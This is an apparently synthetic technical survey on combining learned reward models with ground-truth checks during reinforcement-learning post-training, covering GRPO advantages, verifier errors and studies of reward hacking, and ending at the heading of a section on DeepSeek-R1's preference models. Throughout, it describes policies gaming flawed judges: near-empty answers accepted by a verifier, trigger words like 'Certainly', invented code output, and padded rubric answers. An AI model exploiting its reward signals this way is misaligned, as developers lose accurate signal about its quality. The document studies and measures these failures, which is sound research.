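# Combining learned reward models with scarce ground-truth checks over a training run

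## Learned rewards, hard checks and the ways to mix them

Reinforcement learning is a common way to improve a language model once it has learned to predict text. The model writes answers, some procedure scores them, and the training algorithm makes the high-scoring answers more likely. A trusted check, such as an expert's reading or a full set of software tests, measures what the developer wants, but it usually costs too much to apply to every answer, or it exists for only some of the questions. A learned reward model can score every answer at little cost, but it is sometimes wrong, and training can push the language model towards answers it scores too high. Many training runs therefore use both, though there is no settled rule for how much each should count or when the balance should shift.

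### The training loop

The model under training is the *policy*. For any prompt, it defines a probability distribution over possible outputs. One training step runs roughly as follows:

1. Draw a batch of prompts.
2. Sample a group of outputs for each prompt from the current policy, often eight or sixteen.
3. Score each output. The score is its *reward*.
4. Compare each output's reward with the rewards of the other outputs for the same prompt.
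5. Adjust the model's weights so that above-average outputs become more probable and below-average ones less so.

The next step starts from the adjusted policy, so the distribution of outputs to be scored changes at every step, and a scoring error that hardly matters at step 1 can have a large effect by step 500.

For the comparison in step 4, many current runs use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Earlier algorithms trained a second network to predict how well the policy would do on a prompt. GRPO uses the group's own average instead. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of errors in automatic checks, write the *group-relative advantage* of output i in a group of G as

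Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / (std(r₁, …, r_G) + ε)

where rᵢ is the output's reward, std is the standard deviation and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, takes a mathematics question that the policy attempts four times, with rewards 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. If only the first attempt were right, the mean would drop to 0.25 and the standard deviation to about 0.43. The right answer would then get an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58, so a rare success is reinforced more strongly than a common one. Under the convention of dividing by G − 1 instead of G inside the standard deviation, these advantages would be +1.5 and −0.5. *OR Else* (2026) lists this convention, along with group size and the diversity of the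 rewards, among the things that affect how informative the estimate is. Some variants of GRPO drop the standard deviation.

Only reward differences within a group matter, so adding the same constant to all four rewards changes nothing. If all four outputs get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes no learning signal. This often happens when the reward is pass or fail and the question is very hard or very easy, which is one reason to add a graded, learned score even where a reliable check exists.

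Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024) point out in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* that GRPO also gives every token (a word or piece of a word) in an output the same advantage, so a bad step in a solution that still ends well becomes more likely along with the good ones.

Two mechanisms keep the updates moderate. The algorithm caps the effect of any change in a token's probability beyond a narrow band, typically about 20 per cent either way. Most versions also subtract a penalty based on the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's output distribution has moved from that of a fixed reference model, usually the one training started from. The penalty limits how far a policy can follow a faulty score but doesn't correct the score itself.

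### What a reward model learns from

A *reward model* is a neural network that predicts how good an output is. Developers usually build one from an existing language model by adding a small layer that returns a single number for each pair of prompt and output.

The most common training data are human preferences. Wang and colleagues describe a procedure in which people rank four to nine outputs for the same prompt, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs. For each pair, training reduces the loss

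loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

A one-point lead corresponds to a predicted 73 per cent chance that a person would prefer the higher-scoring output, and a two-point lead to 88 per cent. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that only the difference between scores matters, so adding a constant to all of them doesn't change the predicted preferences. The score therefore has no natural zero, and one point has no fixed value relative to a correct answer. Anyone who adds the score to a pass-or-fail verdict has to choose a scale first, and that choice affects how much the learned score counts.

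Reward models can also learn from other labels. An *outcome reward model* trains on solutions marked right or wrong and estimates the probability that an output ends in a correct answer. A *process reward model* trains on labels for the individual steps of a solution and scores each step. It can therefore assign credit more finely than a single reward for the whole output can, but it also produces many more scores that may be wrong.

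In each case the training set is a sample of outputs, often written by an earlier version of the policy. The predictions will probably be worse on outputs unlike those in the sample. Reinforcement learning tends to produce such outputs, since its purpose is to change what the policy writes.

### Verifiers, and why ground truth is scarce

A *verifier* accepts or rejects an output, which in the simplest case means a reward of 1 or 0. Gupta and Joshi group verifiers by their method. Some extract a final answer and compare it with an answer key, some execute the output, for example by running a program against a set of tests, and some are language models that compare the output with a reference solution. A *false positive* is a wrong output that the verifier accepts. A *false negative* is a right output that it rejects, for instance when the key has "1/2", the model writes "0.5" and the software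 compares only the characters. A verifier is *weak* when it accepts some wrong outputs. For example, a test suite with three cases is weak if a program can pass all three and fail on a fourth.

*Ground truth* is the trusted judgement of an output, such as a correct answer key, a full test suite or a careful human label. A verifier's verdict is ground truth only if its key or tests deserve that trust and it checks what the developer wants to measure. If the goal is valid reasoning and the verifier checks only the final answer, a correct answer reached through a mistaken argument is a false positive. Verma similarly notes that when a program checks something other than the real goal, flattery can't raise the score, but a policy will still optimize whatever the program measures.

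In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) define a hypothetical ground-truth verifier that is correct on every output. They observe that it is often too expensive or technically impossible to run, so developers replace it with a cheaper one. Much of the expense comes from the scale of training. Their small experiments sample 256 outputs per step. A run of 1,000 steps at that size would produce 256,000 outputs, and a person checking each one for five minutes would need over 21,000 hours, or about ten years of full-time work. Reward models exist to spare people this labour, as *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) notes. Slow tests cause the same problem with machine time.

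Many questions in medicine, science and open-ended writing have no answer key, which is a different kind of scarcity. Checking one more output takes almost no effort if the question has a key, but no amount of computing can supply a verdict without one. When checks are slow or expensive, a developer can still choose which outputs to check, whereas missing keys limit checking to the questions that have them, and the developer may have had no say in which questions those are.

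A *proxy signal* is any score that a developer can compute for every output but that may be wrong. The standard example is a reward model, but a partial test suite, a simulator, or agreement with the majority of the policy's own answers can also be used. These signals go wrong in different ways. A partial test suite has fixed gaps, while a majority vote changes with the policy, so if the policy drifts towards giving the same wrong answer most of the time, the vote will score that answer as correct.

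### Exploitation, noise and overfitting

*Exploitation* occurs when the policy's score on a proxy reward rises through the proxy's errors while ground-truth quality stalls or falls. It happens in real training runs and is also called reward hacking or overoptimization, though the definitions differ slightly. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) defines overoptimization as optimizing against a reward model so far that the true objective suffers. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses "reward hacking" only when the optimized policy's true reward is lower than that of a base policy. By that standard, a run that gains ten points of true quality and then loses five does not count as reward hacking. Under the broader definition of exploitation, the second half of that run counts if the proxy score kept rising through the proxy's errors. The broader definition is more useful for deciding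 when to change the reward.

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy reward unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. They show that, over the set of all stochastic policies, this holds only if one of the two reward functions is constant and therefore useless as a guide. Real training explores a much smaller set of policies, so the result does not make exploitation inevitable, but it does suggest that developers should not expect to rule it out by careful design of the proxy alone.

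Many errors in a learned reward are harmless, or nearly so. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the simple example of a score that equals the true reward plus a constant. Every value is wrong, but the ranking is perfect, and computing the group-relative advantage removes the constant.

Random label noise does more damage, but it mostly just slows learning. If a verifier accepts 10 per cent of wrong outputs and rejects 20 per cent of right ones at random, a right output earns an average reward of 0.8 and a wrong one 0.1. The gap shrinks from 1 to 0.7 but still favours the right output. Gupta and Joshi give the general factor as 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻, where ρ⁺ is the false-positive rate and ρ⁻ the false-negative rate. As long as this factor is positive, the average update goes in the right direction, although final accuracy may also be lower with a fixed training budget or a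 KL penalty.

Suppose a verifier accepts any output containing a certain phrase, and 2 per cent of the policy's wrong outputs contain it at the start. A test before training would find a false-positive rate of 2 per cent, the same as for a verifier that errs at random on one wrong output in fifty. But every output with the phrase receives full reward, so it scores above its group's average whenever other outputs in the group fail. Training then makes such outputs more common, and the false-positive rate climbs, conceivably to 100 per cent. Egashira and colleagues distinguish random noise, whose error rates stay constant throughout training, from systematic errors, which depend on the question and the output and whose rates can therefore change as the policy learns to trigger or avoid them. Gupta and Joshi call a systematic false positive exploitable when the policy can produce its trigger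 often enough for training to reinforce it. A reward signal's average accuracy, measured once before the run, is therefore a poor predictor of its accuracy later in training.

Exploitation also differs from overfitting, although both make the training curve look better than the model is. An overfitted model does well on its training examples and worse on new examples of the same task, so a developer can detect the problem by holding some examples back. In overoptimization, Lambert explains, the model does get better at what the reward model measures, but that measure is inaccurate. Held-out prompts don't expose this problem, because the policy's answers to them will also score well on the reward model and may be just as bad. A developer has to check fresh outputs of the current policy against ground truth. Overfitting can still contribute earlier, since a reward model that overfits its preference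 data will have errors for the policy to exploit.

### Adding a verdict to a score

The simplest way to use both signals is a weighted sum:

R = w × v + (1 − w) × s

Here v is the verdict (1 for right, 0 for wrong), s is a learned score scaled between 0 and 1, and w is the *mixing weight*, the share that comes from ground truth.

A wrong answer with a learned score of 0.9 earns 0.9(1 − w), and a right answer with a learned score of 0.3 earns w + 0.3(1 − w). The wrong answer earns more when 0.6(1 − w) is greater than w, which happens when w is below 0.375. In general, if the wrong answer's learned score is higher by d, the threshold is d / (1 + d). Since d cannot exceed 1 on this scale, a weight above 0.5 guarantees that every right answer earns more than every wrong one. This guarantee does not hold if the learned score has no upper limit.

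GRPO compares each output's reward with the average of its group, so an answer can score higher than another and still not be reinforced. The table puts these two answers, A and B, in a group of four and shows how far each reward is above or below the group mean, before any division by the standard deviation.

| Output | Verdict | Learned score | w = 0.2 | w = 0.4 | w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
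| A | right | 0.3 | −0.10 | +0.05 | +0.125 |
| B | wrong | 0.9 | +0.18 | +0.01 | −0.075 |
| C | wrong | 0.2 | −0.38 | −0.41 | −0.425 |
| D | right | 0.8 | +0.30 | +0.35 | +0.375 |

At w = 0.2, the update makes a right answer less likely and a wrong one more likely. At w = 0.4, which is past the threshold, A scores higher than B, but the update still makes B slightly more likely because C lowers the average.

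When every answer in a group is wrong, every verdict is 0 and the rewards are just (1 − w) × s. The factor 1 − w is in both the numerator and the denominator of the advantage formula, so it cancels out, apart from the tiny effect of ε. Even at w = 0.99, the learned score alone determines, at full strength, which wrong answers the update favours. The same happens in groups where every answer is right. A developer who assumes that a high w makes the learned score a minor tie-breaker may be wrong about a large part of the batch.

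### What else a designer can vary

A developer can also apply the weight w to the gradients (the directions in which to adjust the model's parameters) instead of the rewards. This means computing one advantage from the verdicts and another from the learned scores, normalizing each separately, and taking a weighted average of the resulting gradients. In a group where every answer is wrong, the verdicts then contribute nothing, and the learned scores' contribution is still scaled by 1 − w, as the developer intended.

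A *schedule* changes the mixing weight during the run. It may follow a fixed plan, such as switching at a certain step, or respond to measurements, such as how often the learned score and ground truth disagree on recent outputs. Both orders have sensible arguments behind them. Early in a run, a weak policy may get almost nothing right, but a graded score can still reward partial progress, which favours starting with the learned score and moving to hard checks later. But every step trained on a learned score gives the policy another chance to find the score's errors, which favours using it only briefly at the end. The better order probably depends on how often the starting policy succeeds and how quickly it finds errors that raise its reward.

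A *gate* applies the learned score only where the verifier's verdict permits it. Under a simple gate, accepted outputs receive a learned score on top of their verdict and rejected ones get zero, so output B in the table would get zero whatever its score. Groups with no accepted answer then give no signal again, and the learned score can't make up for the verifier wrongly rejecting a correct answer. If a weak verifier accepts a wrong output, that output also receives the learned score.

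The developer also has to choose which outputs to check against ground truth. An *audit* is a ground-truth check of one output that the learned reward model has already scored. Auditing outputs at random gives a fair estimate of how often the reward model is wrong, but it finds few rare errors. If 2 per cent of outputs are exploits, 100 random audits will catch about two. Concentrating audits on suspicious outputs, such as those with unusually high scores, may catch more, but the developer must then correct for the selection to estimate the error rate for the whole batch. The developer must also decide how to use each result. It can replace the learned score for that output, trigger a penalty, or help to estimate and remove the reward model's average error across unaudited outputs.

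Finally, a developer can use ground-truth labels on the current policy's outputs for *retraining* the reward model. A single label can then change the scores of many similar outputs, whereas a verdict used directly as a reward affects only its own group. The gain depends on how well the reward model generalizes from the new labels. If it generalizes badly, retraining fixes one error but leaves similar ones, which the policy keeps exploiting until the next round of labels.

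## Training on a learned judge alone: when the score parts from the truth

In the simplest case, the mixing weight is zero, so a learned signal supplies the whole reward and ground truth is used only to measure the results. These runs show how long a learned signal stays useful by itself, which a developer would want to know before deciding when to add ground-truth checks.

In their 2022 scaling-laws paper, Gao, Schulman and Hilton used one "gold" reward model as a substitute for the truth and optimized policies against other reward models. As a policy moved away from its starting point, its gold score rose and then fell, even though its training score kept improving.

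Later studies found curves of the same shape in quite different settings. Many developers now prompt a language model to act as a *judge* and grade each answer against an answer key or a list of criteria. Researchers have also replaced the gold reward model with stronger references, such as panels of frontier models or, in one case, an exact computation. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes attempts to reduce the decline by averaging several reward models or separating out the effect of answer length.

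### A verifier that did well in static tests

*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) found that when hand-written rules for matching mathematics answers to a key accept an answer, they are right over 99 per cent of the time, but they also reject about 14 per cent of correct answers, mostly because of unusual formatting. Huang and colleagues therefore sent every rejected answer to a small language model, which could overturn the rejection. The reward was only partly learned, since the rules still accepted most of the correct answers. But nothing checked the model's acceptances, so the model alone in effect decided whether a wrong answer was rewarded.

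In this role, an off-the-shelf model with 1.5 billion parameters raised the policy's average on six mathematics benchmarks to 57.3, compared with 55.0 using the rules alone. Huang and colleagues then fine-tuned the same model for verification. On a fixed set of answers that the rules had rejected, its precision (the share of answers it accepted that were correct) rose from 0.68 to 0.73, and its recall (the share of correct answers it accepted) rose from 0.49 to 0.62.

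The verifier that scored better produced the worse training run. At each checkpoint, Huang and colleagues had GPT-4o grade the policy's answers to 1,000 training questions. For about 450 iterations, the training reward stayed close to GPT-4o's score. Then the training reward jumped, GPT-4o's score fell steeply, and benchmark accuracy collapsed. Even the best checkpoint averaged only 55.6. The policy had learned to submit near-empty or meaningless answers that the verifier accepted.

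Huang and colleagues next tested a range of verifiers on deliberately worthless answers. The off-the-shelf model accepted more than 20 per cent of several types of these answers, yet no policy had exploited it in training. They suspect their policies were too weak to find this weakness. If so, a verifier that is safe for one policy may be unsafe for a stronger one. The most robust verifier in these tests, xVerify-3B, gives a verdict without writing out any reasoning. When it supplied the learned part of the reward, the training reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout. Static accuracy would not have identified it as the most robust, because another verifier matched its average precision and had higher recall but accepted more than a quarter of one type of worthless answer.

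### Measuring the gap exactly

GPT-4o can also make mistakes, and it might share some of them with the verifier it is checking. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem with a task whose true reward a program can compute. The task concerns access rules, which allow or block an action depending on ten features, such as the user's role and the tool requested. There are only 124,416 combinations of feature values, so a program can list every smallest set of features that settles a given decision. The policy has to explain a decision, and the exact reward is high when the explanation cites the features that matter and no others.

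Arunkumar and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps on the exact reward and on several degraded versions of it, and recorded the exact reward in every run. One degraded version scored only whether the cited features were enough to settle the decision, so it did not penalize extra features, and the policy began citing more of them. On held-out cases, the score under this version was 0.940, while the exact reward had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. Training on the exact reward from the same starting point raised it to an average of 0.871.

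Before training, they also measured each version's *selection error*, the chance that it prefers the worse of two explanations, with ties counting as half. Where the table gives two results, each comes from a separate run.

| Reward used in training | Selection error | True reward at the end (start: 0.731) | Steps with no learning signal, of 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 | 11, 24 |
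| Cited features are sufficient | 0.208 | 0.667, 0.639 | 68, 51 |
| Cited features include the relevant ones | 0.132 | 0.692 | 75 |
| Decision is right | 0.504 | 0.714 | 137 |
| Exact, with 5% random noise per feature | 0.043 | 0.821 | 0 |
| Exact, with 15% random noise per feature | 0.143 | 0.678, 0.648 | 0 |
| Language model as judge | 0.090 | 0.865 | 26 |

Training on the learned judge worked about as well as training on the exact reward, though this was a single run. The judge had overrated the starting policy's explanations, scoring them 0.884 when their true reward was 0.731, so Arunkumar and colleagues had informally expected the policy to exploit the judge. But the judge mostly ranked explanations correctly, and a group-relative advantage depends on comparisons within the group.

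Selection error doesn't predict the damage by itself. Checking only the decision gave the highest selection error in the table, but nearly every explanation already stated the right decision, so the rewards were equal and most steps taught the policy nothing. Arunkumar and colleagues therefore fit the formula

damage ≈ β × s × u

where damage is the true reward lost relative to the exact run, s is the selection error on the training tasks, and u is the share of steps with a learning signal. The coefficient β was 1.81 for rewards that score explanations too high on average and 0.77 for those that score them too low.

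On a second implementation, overly generous rewards again did more harm per unit of selection error, but the coefficients changed. The loss from the sufficiency reward was 0.218 in the original experiments but between 0.017 and 0.096 in ten new runs, and the explanations tested did not account for the difference. A developer can therefore use the measurements to identify a risky reward, but they don't reliably give the size of the loss, and they don't show the step at which it begins.

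### Rubric judges and the exploitation rate

For open-ended questions, a developer can write a *rubric*, a list of weighted criteria such as "mentions when to seek emergency care". A judge marks each criterion as met or unmet, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies on medical and science questions with either a weak or a strong judge. They compared each judge with the majority verdict of a reference panel made up of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the panel on 83 per cent of medical criteria and 76 per cent of science criteria. The strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on 92 per cent of both.

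Their *exploitation rate* is the share of newly earned credit that the panel rejects:

exploitation rate at checkpoint t = Σ w N J / Σ w N

The sums run over all criteria for all test prompts, and w is the weight of a criterion. N is 1 if the training judge credits the criterion at checkpoint t but did not at the previous checkpoint, 25 steps earlier, and 0 otherwise. J is 1 if all three panel members reject the credit, and 0 otherwise. If the policy gains credit on criteria with a total weight of 20, and the panel unanimously rejects the credit for 13 of that 20, the rate is 65 per cent. Counting only new credit separates what the policy learns in training from errors that the judge already made on the starting policy's answers. Requiring a unanimous rejection makes the measure conservative.

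Under the weak judge, the rate rose from 39 to 65 per cent on medical questions and from 63 to 75 per cent on science questions. Under the strong judge, it stayed between 15 and 21 per cent on medical questions and between 19 and 28 per cent on science questions, with no upward trend. The weak judge was therefore wrong about a growing share of what the policy learned, even though its initial agreement with the panel had looked acceptable.

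Mahmoud and colleagues also tested the medical policies on HealthBench, a separate benchmark with rubrics written by physicians. The policy trained with the weak judge peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and fell to 0.277 by step 450. The policy trained with the strong judge finished at 0.316. The training reward could not be used to decide when to stop, because it was highest at or near the last checkpoint in every run.

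The researchers propose a warning sign that needs no outside judge. At each checkpoint, the policy writes answers with the rubric in its prompt. The researchers then compare the average log-probability per token that the policy assigns to those answers with and without the rubric. A small gap means the policy already tends to write as it would if it could see the rubric. In all four main runs, this gap was smallest within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. That is useful but imprecise, because the main medical run lasted only about 475 steps. The researchers also ran each configuration only once.

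A better judge can't correct an incomplete rubric. When the models on the panel used the rubric, they preferred the medical policy trained with the strong judge to the starting policy on 85.8 per cent of prompts, but without the rubric they preferred the starting policy on 78.4 per cent. The trained policy's answers were more complete but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90 per cent of the rubric's weight rewarded answers for including something, so padding and false statements lowered the score only a little.

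### Dropping criteria to slow the decline

Yang and colleagues saw a similar peak with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the reference. On difficult HealthBench questions, the reference score for an 8-billion-parameter policy peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72 per cent. On science questions, the reference score peaked near step 200 and then fell by more than 21 points.

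Their remedy, rubric dropout, leaves out a random part of each rubric at every training step. All answers to the same prompt face the same reduced rubric, so their scores remain comparable. If a fraction f of the criteria drops out, an answer's advantage before standardization averages 1 − f times its usual value. If each criterion drops out independently, the variance is

f(1 − f) × Σ wₖ² δₖ²

where wₖ is the weight of criterion k and δₖ is the difference between the answer's verdict on it and the group average. Suppose one answer leads its group through a single criterion of weight 10, and another through ten criteria of weight 1, with equal δ throughout. Their leads are the same size on average, but the first has ten times the variance. A trick that satisfies one heavily weighted criterion therefore gets a less steady reward than a broad improvement. Yang and colleagues offer this as an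 intuition for why dropout helps and do not claim to have established the mechanism.

With about half the criteria dropped, the 8-billion-parameter policy's reference score over steps 400 to 600 averaged 30.1 on medical questions and 57.4 on science questions, compared with 28.2 and 50.4 without dropout. The peaks changed much less. The science score still fell by 16.4 points after its peak, compared with 21.5 without dropout. Dropping near-duplicate criteria together helped further. If two criteria reward the same thing, independent dropout at 50 per cent removes both only a quarter of the time.

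### The case for a cheap judge

Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues reach a more reassuring conclusion in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (September 2026). They screened 52 models as rubric judges and chose 12 to train policies of up to 8 billion parameters on medical, legal and financial questions. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 graded the results. The experiments used over 11,000 GPU-hours.

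A judge's agreement with these references poorly predicted the final ranking. On a mixed set of HealthBench questions, an 8-billion-parameter policy scored 0.37 after training with GPT-OSS-20B and 0.46 after training with Grok 4.20, although GPT-OSS-20B agreed better with the references. Training with Gemma 4 26B, an open-weight model, produced a score of 0.45, close to the highest. Across all domains, policies trained with Gemma averaged 0.010 below the best available result and achieved 95 per cent of the possible improvement. Grading 1,000 HealthBench tasks cost $0.45 with Gemma and $133.20 with Claude Opus 4.6.

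Plesner and colleagues picked Gemma after seeing the training results, which probably makes it look better than it is. They also tried choosing a judge without those results, by taking the cheapest one with at least 80 per cent accuracy, or the cheapest overall if none qualified. Policies trained with judges chosen this way averaged 0.027 below the best and achieved 82 per cent of the improvement, but only 46 per cent on the mixed HealthBench set. Policies trained with Qwen3 8B as the judge ended below their starting scores, even though it agreed with the references about as well as Gemma did.

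#### Random and systematic errors

The conflict with the exploitation studies may have arisen because the cheap judges made mostly random errors. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, April 2026) had tested random errors in code training. Its main experiment inverted the test results for a whole group of programs with probability p, with a new random draw each time a question came up. Both error rates then equal p, so Gupta and Joshi's factor for the signal strength that remains under random noise is 1 − 2p. At 20 per cent noise, the signal keeps 60 per cent of its strength, ignoring the effects of clipping and format penalties. At that noise level, the policy's scores late in training were within one point of those from clean training, although the confidence interval allowed a loss of almost three points. Performance dropped substantially at 40 per cent noise.

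Random noise can do more harm than this. Arunkumar and colleagues flipped each of ten features with probability 0.15, so about 80 per cent of explanations contained at least one error (1 − 0.85¹⁰ ≈ 0.80). The true reward fell below its starting value. Error rates from different studies are hard to compare unless the studies count errors the same way, such as per feature or per explanation.

Systematic errors can do much more harm than random ones, even when they are rare at first. Egashira and colleagues trained models on decimal arithmetic using verifiers with known flaws. Moderate random noise only delayed learning. Systematic false negatives had the same effect, because the policy learned to avoid whatever triggered them. When the verifier accepted every answer containing "Certainly", the policy added the word to mostly sound reasoning, and accuracy levelled off too early. When the trigger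 was "python", the policy wrote code with invented output, and accuracy fell almost to zero.

To explain the difference, they average the true advantage over all outputs that contain the trigger. If the average is positive, outputs with the trigger tend to be good, and rewarding it usually leads to a plateau. If the average is negative and the trigger is common at the start, training collapses. A rare trigger with a negative average tends to disappear.

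The April experiments on random noise therefore provide little evidence about a judge with persistent blind spots, which Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye note that they did not model. The September study used real language models as judges, and their errors are unlikely to be random. Mahmoud and colleagues found the same few mistakes recurring under both judges, such as crediting an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion. The difference between random and systematic errors explains the April result better than the September one.

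#### Training length, reference judges and the meaning of "cheap"

Training length is a more promising explanation. The September study evaluated its HealthBench policies at step 99 and its legal and financial ones at step 49. In the other two rubric studies, quality under a weak judge peaked between about step 200 and step 250. Steps differ in size, but the number of graded answers shows a similar gap. The September HealthBench runs had used about 96,000 graded answers by step 99, while Mahmoud and colleagues' prompt and step counts imply roughly 400,000 by their HealthBench peak. However, the September runs had no effective KL penalty, so their policies may have moved further per answer.

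There were also signs of drift. The average length of answers to the legal and financial questions grew from around 2,000 tokens to about 4,900, just under the 5,000 limit. Plesner and colleagues did not test specifically for exploitation, and they say the growth could reflect either useful detail or padding.

The choice of reference judges probably explains little of the difference between this study and that of Mahmoud and colleagues, since both used recent models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to grade against rubrics. In both studies, this rubric-based grading can't detect the decline that appeared when Mahmoud and colleagues removed the rubric.

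A cheap judge can also be strong. GPT-OSS-120B, the strong judge in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, was one of the 12 September candidates and cost about a twentieth as much as Claude Opus 4.6 in the screening.

The two sets of results may conflict less than they seem to. Mahmoud and colleagues report that their weak-judge policy lost a quarter of its HealthBench gain after the peak, which implies a starting score of about 0.23. It still finished at 0.277, with a little over half of the strong-judge policy's improvement. Comparing only final scores would have shown a usable policy about four points behind the better one, a smaller gap than the worst average shortfall in the September study, but not that the policy was getting worse. Continuing the Gemma-trained runs to step 500 would directly test whether they also peak.

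### When to stop trusting the score

A developer can't tell from a judge's static accuracy when to shift weight towards ground truth. In one experiment, Egashira and colleagues used a verifier that accepted wrong answers just above or below the correct value. Removing the tolerance on one side lowered the initial error rate but made the trained policy worse, apparently because the remaining errors pushed the policy consistently in one direction.

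Exploitation also starts at widely varying times when the judge stays the same. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, added a bonus to a judge's score for one irrelevant feature at a time, such as certain words or self-praise. Exploitation began between steps 68 and 478 in six of the eight settings and did not appear during the run in the other two. For the six settings where it appeared, they used an *odds ratio* to measure how strongly the feature was associated with good answers in the first 60 steps. A ratio above 1 means the feature is more common in good answers than in poor ones.

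Exploitation began by step 116 in runs with ratios of 0.91 or more, and after step 450 in runs with ratios of 0.57 or less. A feature that often accompanies good work gets reinforced along with it, so the policy learns to exploit the bonus sooner. The evidence comes from only six runs with one small model, and calculating the ratio requires knowing the feature in advance. But the results suggest that the timing depends on what the policy already tends to write, which no test of the judge on a fixed set of answers can measure.

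A developer therefore has to look for the turning point during the run. The training score can't reveal it, because answers that the judge wrongly rewards also raise the score. Yang and colleagues graded fresh answers with a stronger judge every 20 steps, which was affordable even though that judge cost 20 times as much per token as the training judge. A growing gap between the two judges' scores is a reason to shift weight to ground truth, retrain the reward model or stop.

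How much ground truth a run needs also depends on the kind of error. Egashira and colleagues replaced the flawed verifier with a perfect one at regular intervals. When the flaw caused a plateau, using the perfect verifier on one step in ten recovered most of the lost accuracy. When the flaw caused a collapse, one step in ten only slightly delayed it, but one step in two prevented it. In most cases the policy kept triggering the flaw but learned to combine the trigger with correct reasoning. The flawed verifier then accepted nearly everything and so provided almost no training signal, and the policy learned mainly from the perfect verifier.

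## DeepSeek-R1: hard checks first, a preference model at the end

A developer who can't predict when a learned reward will stop being useful can still limit how long the policy trains on it. The Chinese company DeepSeek did this with its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a process that relies on hard checks for almost all of training and uses preference models only in the last 400 steps.

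### The order of the rewards

DeepSeek first trained an experimental model, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning alone, without a reward model. Simple rules computed the reward, giving equal weight to accuracy and format. For accuracy, a final answer had to match the key or a program had to pass its tests. For format, the reasoning had to be enclosed in certain tags. R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. But its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, and it did poorly at writing and open-ended questions, which the rules couldn't score.

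R1 itself went through four stages:

1. DeepSeek fine-tuned its base model on thousands of examples of readable reasoning.
2. A first stage of reinforcement learning used the rule-based rewards, plus a bonus equal to the share of words in the reasoning that were in the right language.
3. The resulting model wrote many solutions, and DeepSeek kept the correct ones, with another model judging some of them against reference answers. DeepSeek then fine-tuned the base model afresh on about 600,000 of these solutions and 200,000 examples of other work, such as writing and translation.
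4. A second stage of reinforcement learning ran for 1,700 steps. General prompts and preference-model scores entered only in the last 400.

The table gives scores after each stage. On AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard, a language model judges answers to open-ended prompts.

| After stage | AIME 2024 (%) | Codeforces rating | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. First fine-tuning | 59.0 | 1,534 | 50.1 | 77.0 |
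| 2. Rule-based rewards | 74.0 | 1,687 | 55.8 | 73.2 |
| 3. Second fine-tuning | 78.1 | 1,746 | 62.1 | 75.6 |
| 4. Rules, then rules and preferences | 79.8 | 2,029 | 87.6 | 92.3 |

Stage 2 raised the AIME score by 15 points but lowered the Arena-Hard score by almost 4. Stage 4 raised Arena-Hard by nearly 17 points and AlpacaEval by over 25. Guo and colleagues give no scores for step 1,300 of that stage, just before the preference models were added, so the table doesn't show their effect separately. But rule-based rewards had done little for these two benchmarks in stage 2, so most of the gain probably came from the last 400 steps.

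### How the rewards combine

The formula for the second reinforcement learning stage is a plain sum:

Reward = Reward(reasoning) + Reward(general) + Reward(language)

The reasoning term is the rule-based reward for accuracy and format. The general term is the preference model's score plus a format reward. DeepSeek applied the rules to reasoning prompts and the preference models to general prompts. A math answer therefore got no preference score, so a pleasing style could not compensate for a wrong answer, as it can when the reward is a weighted sum of both terms. The share of reasoning prompts in the batch effectively set the weight of each term.

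Guo and colleagues don't give that share, but their training data contained roughly equal numbers of reasoning and general prompts. The first stage used 512 answers per step, and the second kept most of its settings. If the second stage also used 512 answers per step, and about half of them were for general prompts, the preference models scored around 100,000 answers in 400 steps. That is close to the number in the September 2026 study of cheap judges, and about a quarter of the number at which quality peaked in Mahmoud and colleagues' HealthBench runs.

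The usual limits on the size of updates were loose. In the first stage, the KL penalty's coefficient was only 0.001, and DeepSeek replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the penalty didn't tie the policy to its starting point for long. The cap on probability increases took effect only once a probability had grown elevenfold. If these settings carried over to the second stage, the main protection against a faulty preference score was the policy's short exposure to that score.

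### What each preference model sees

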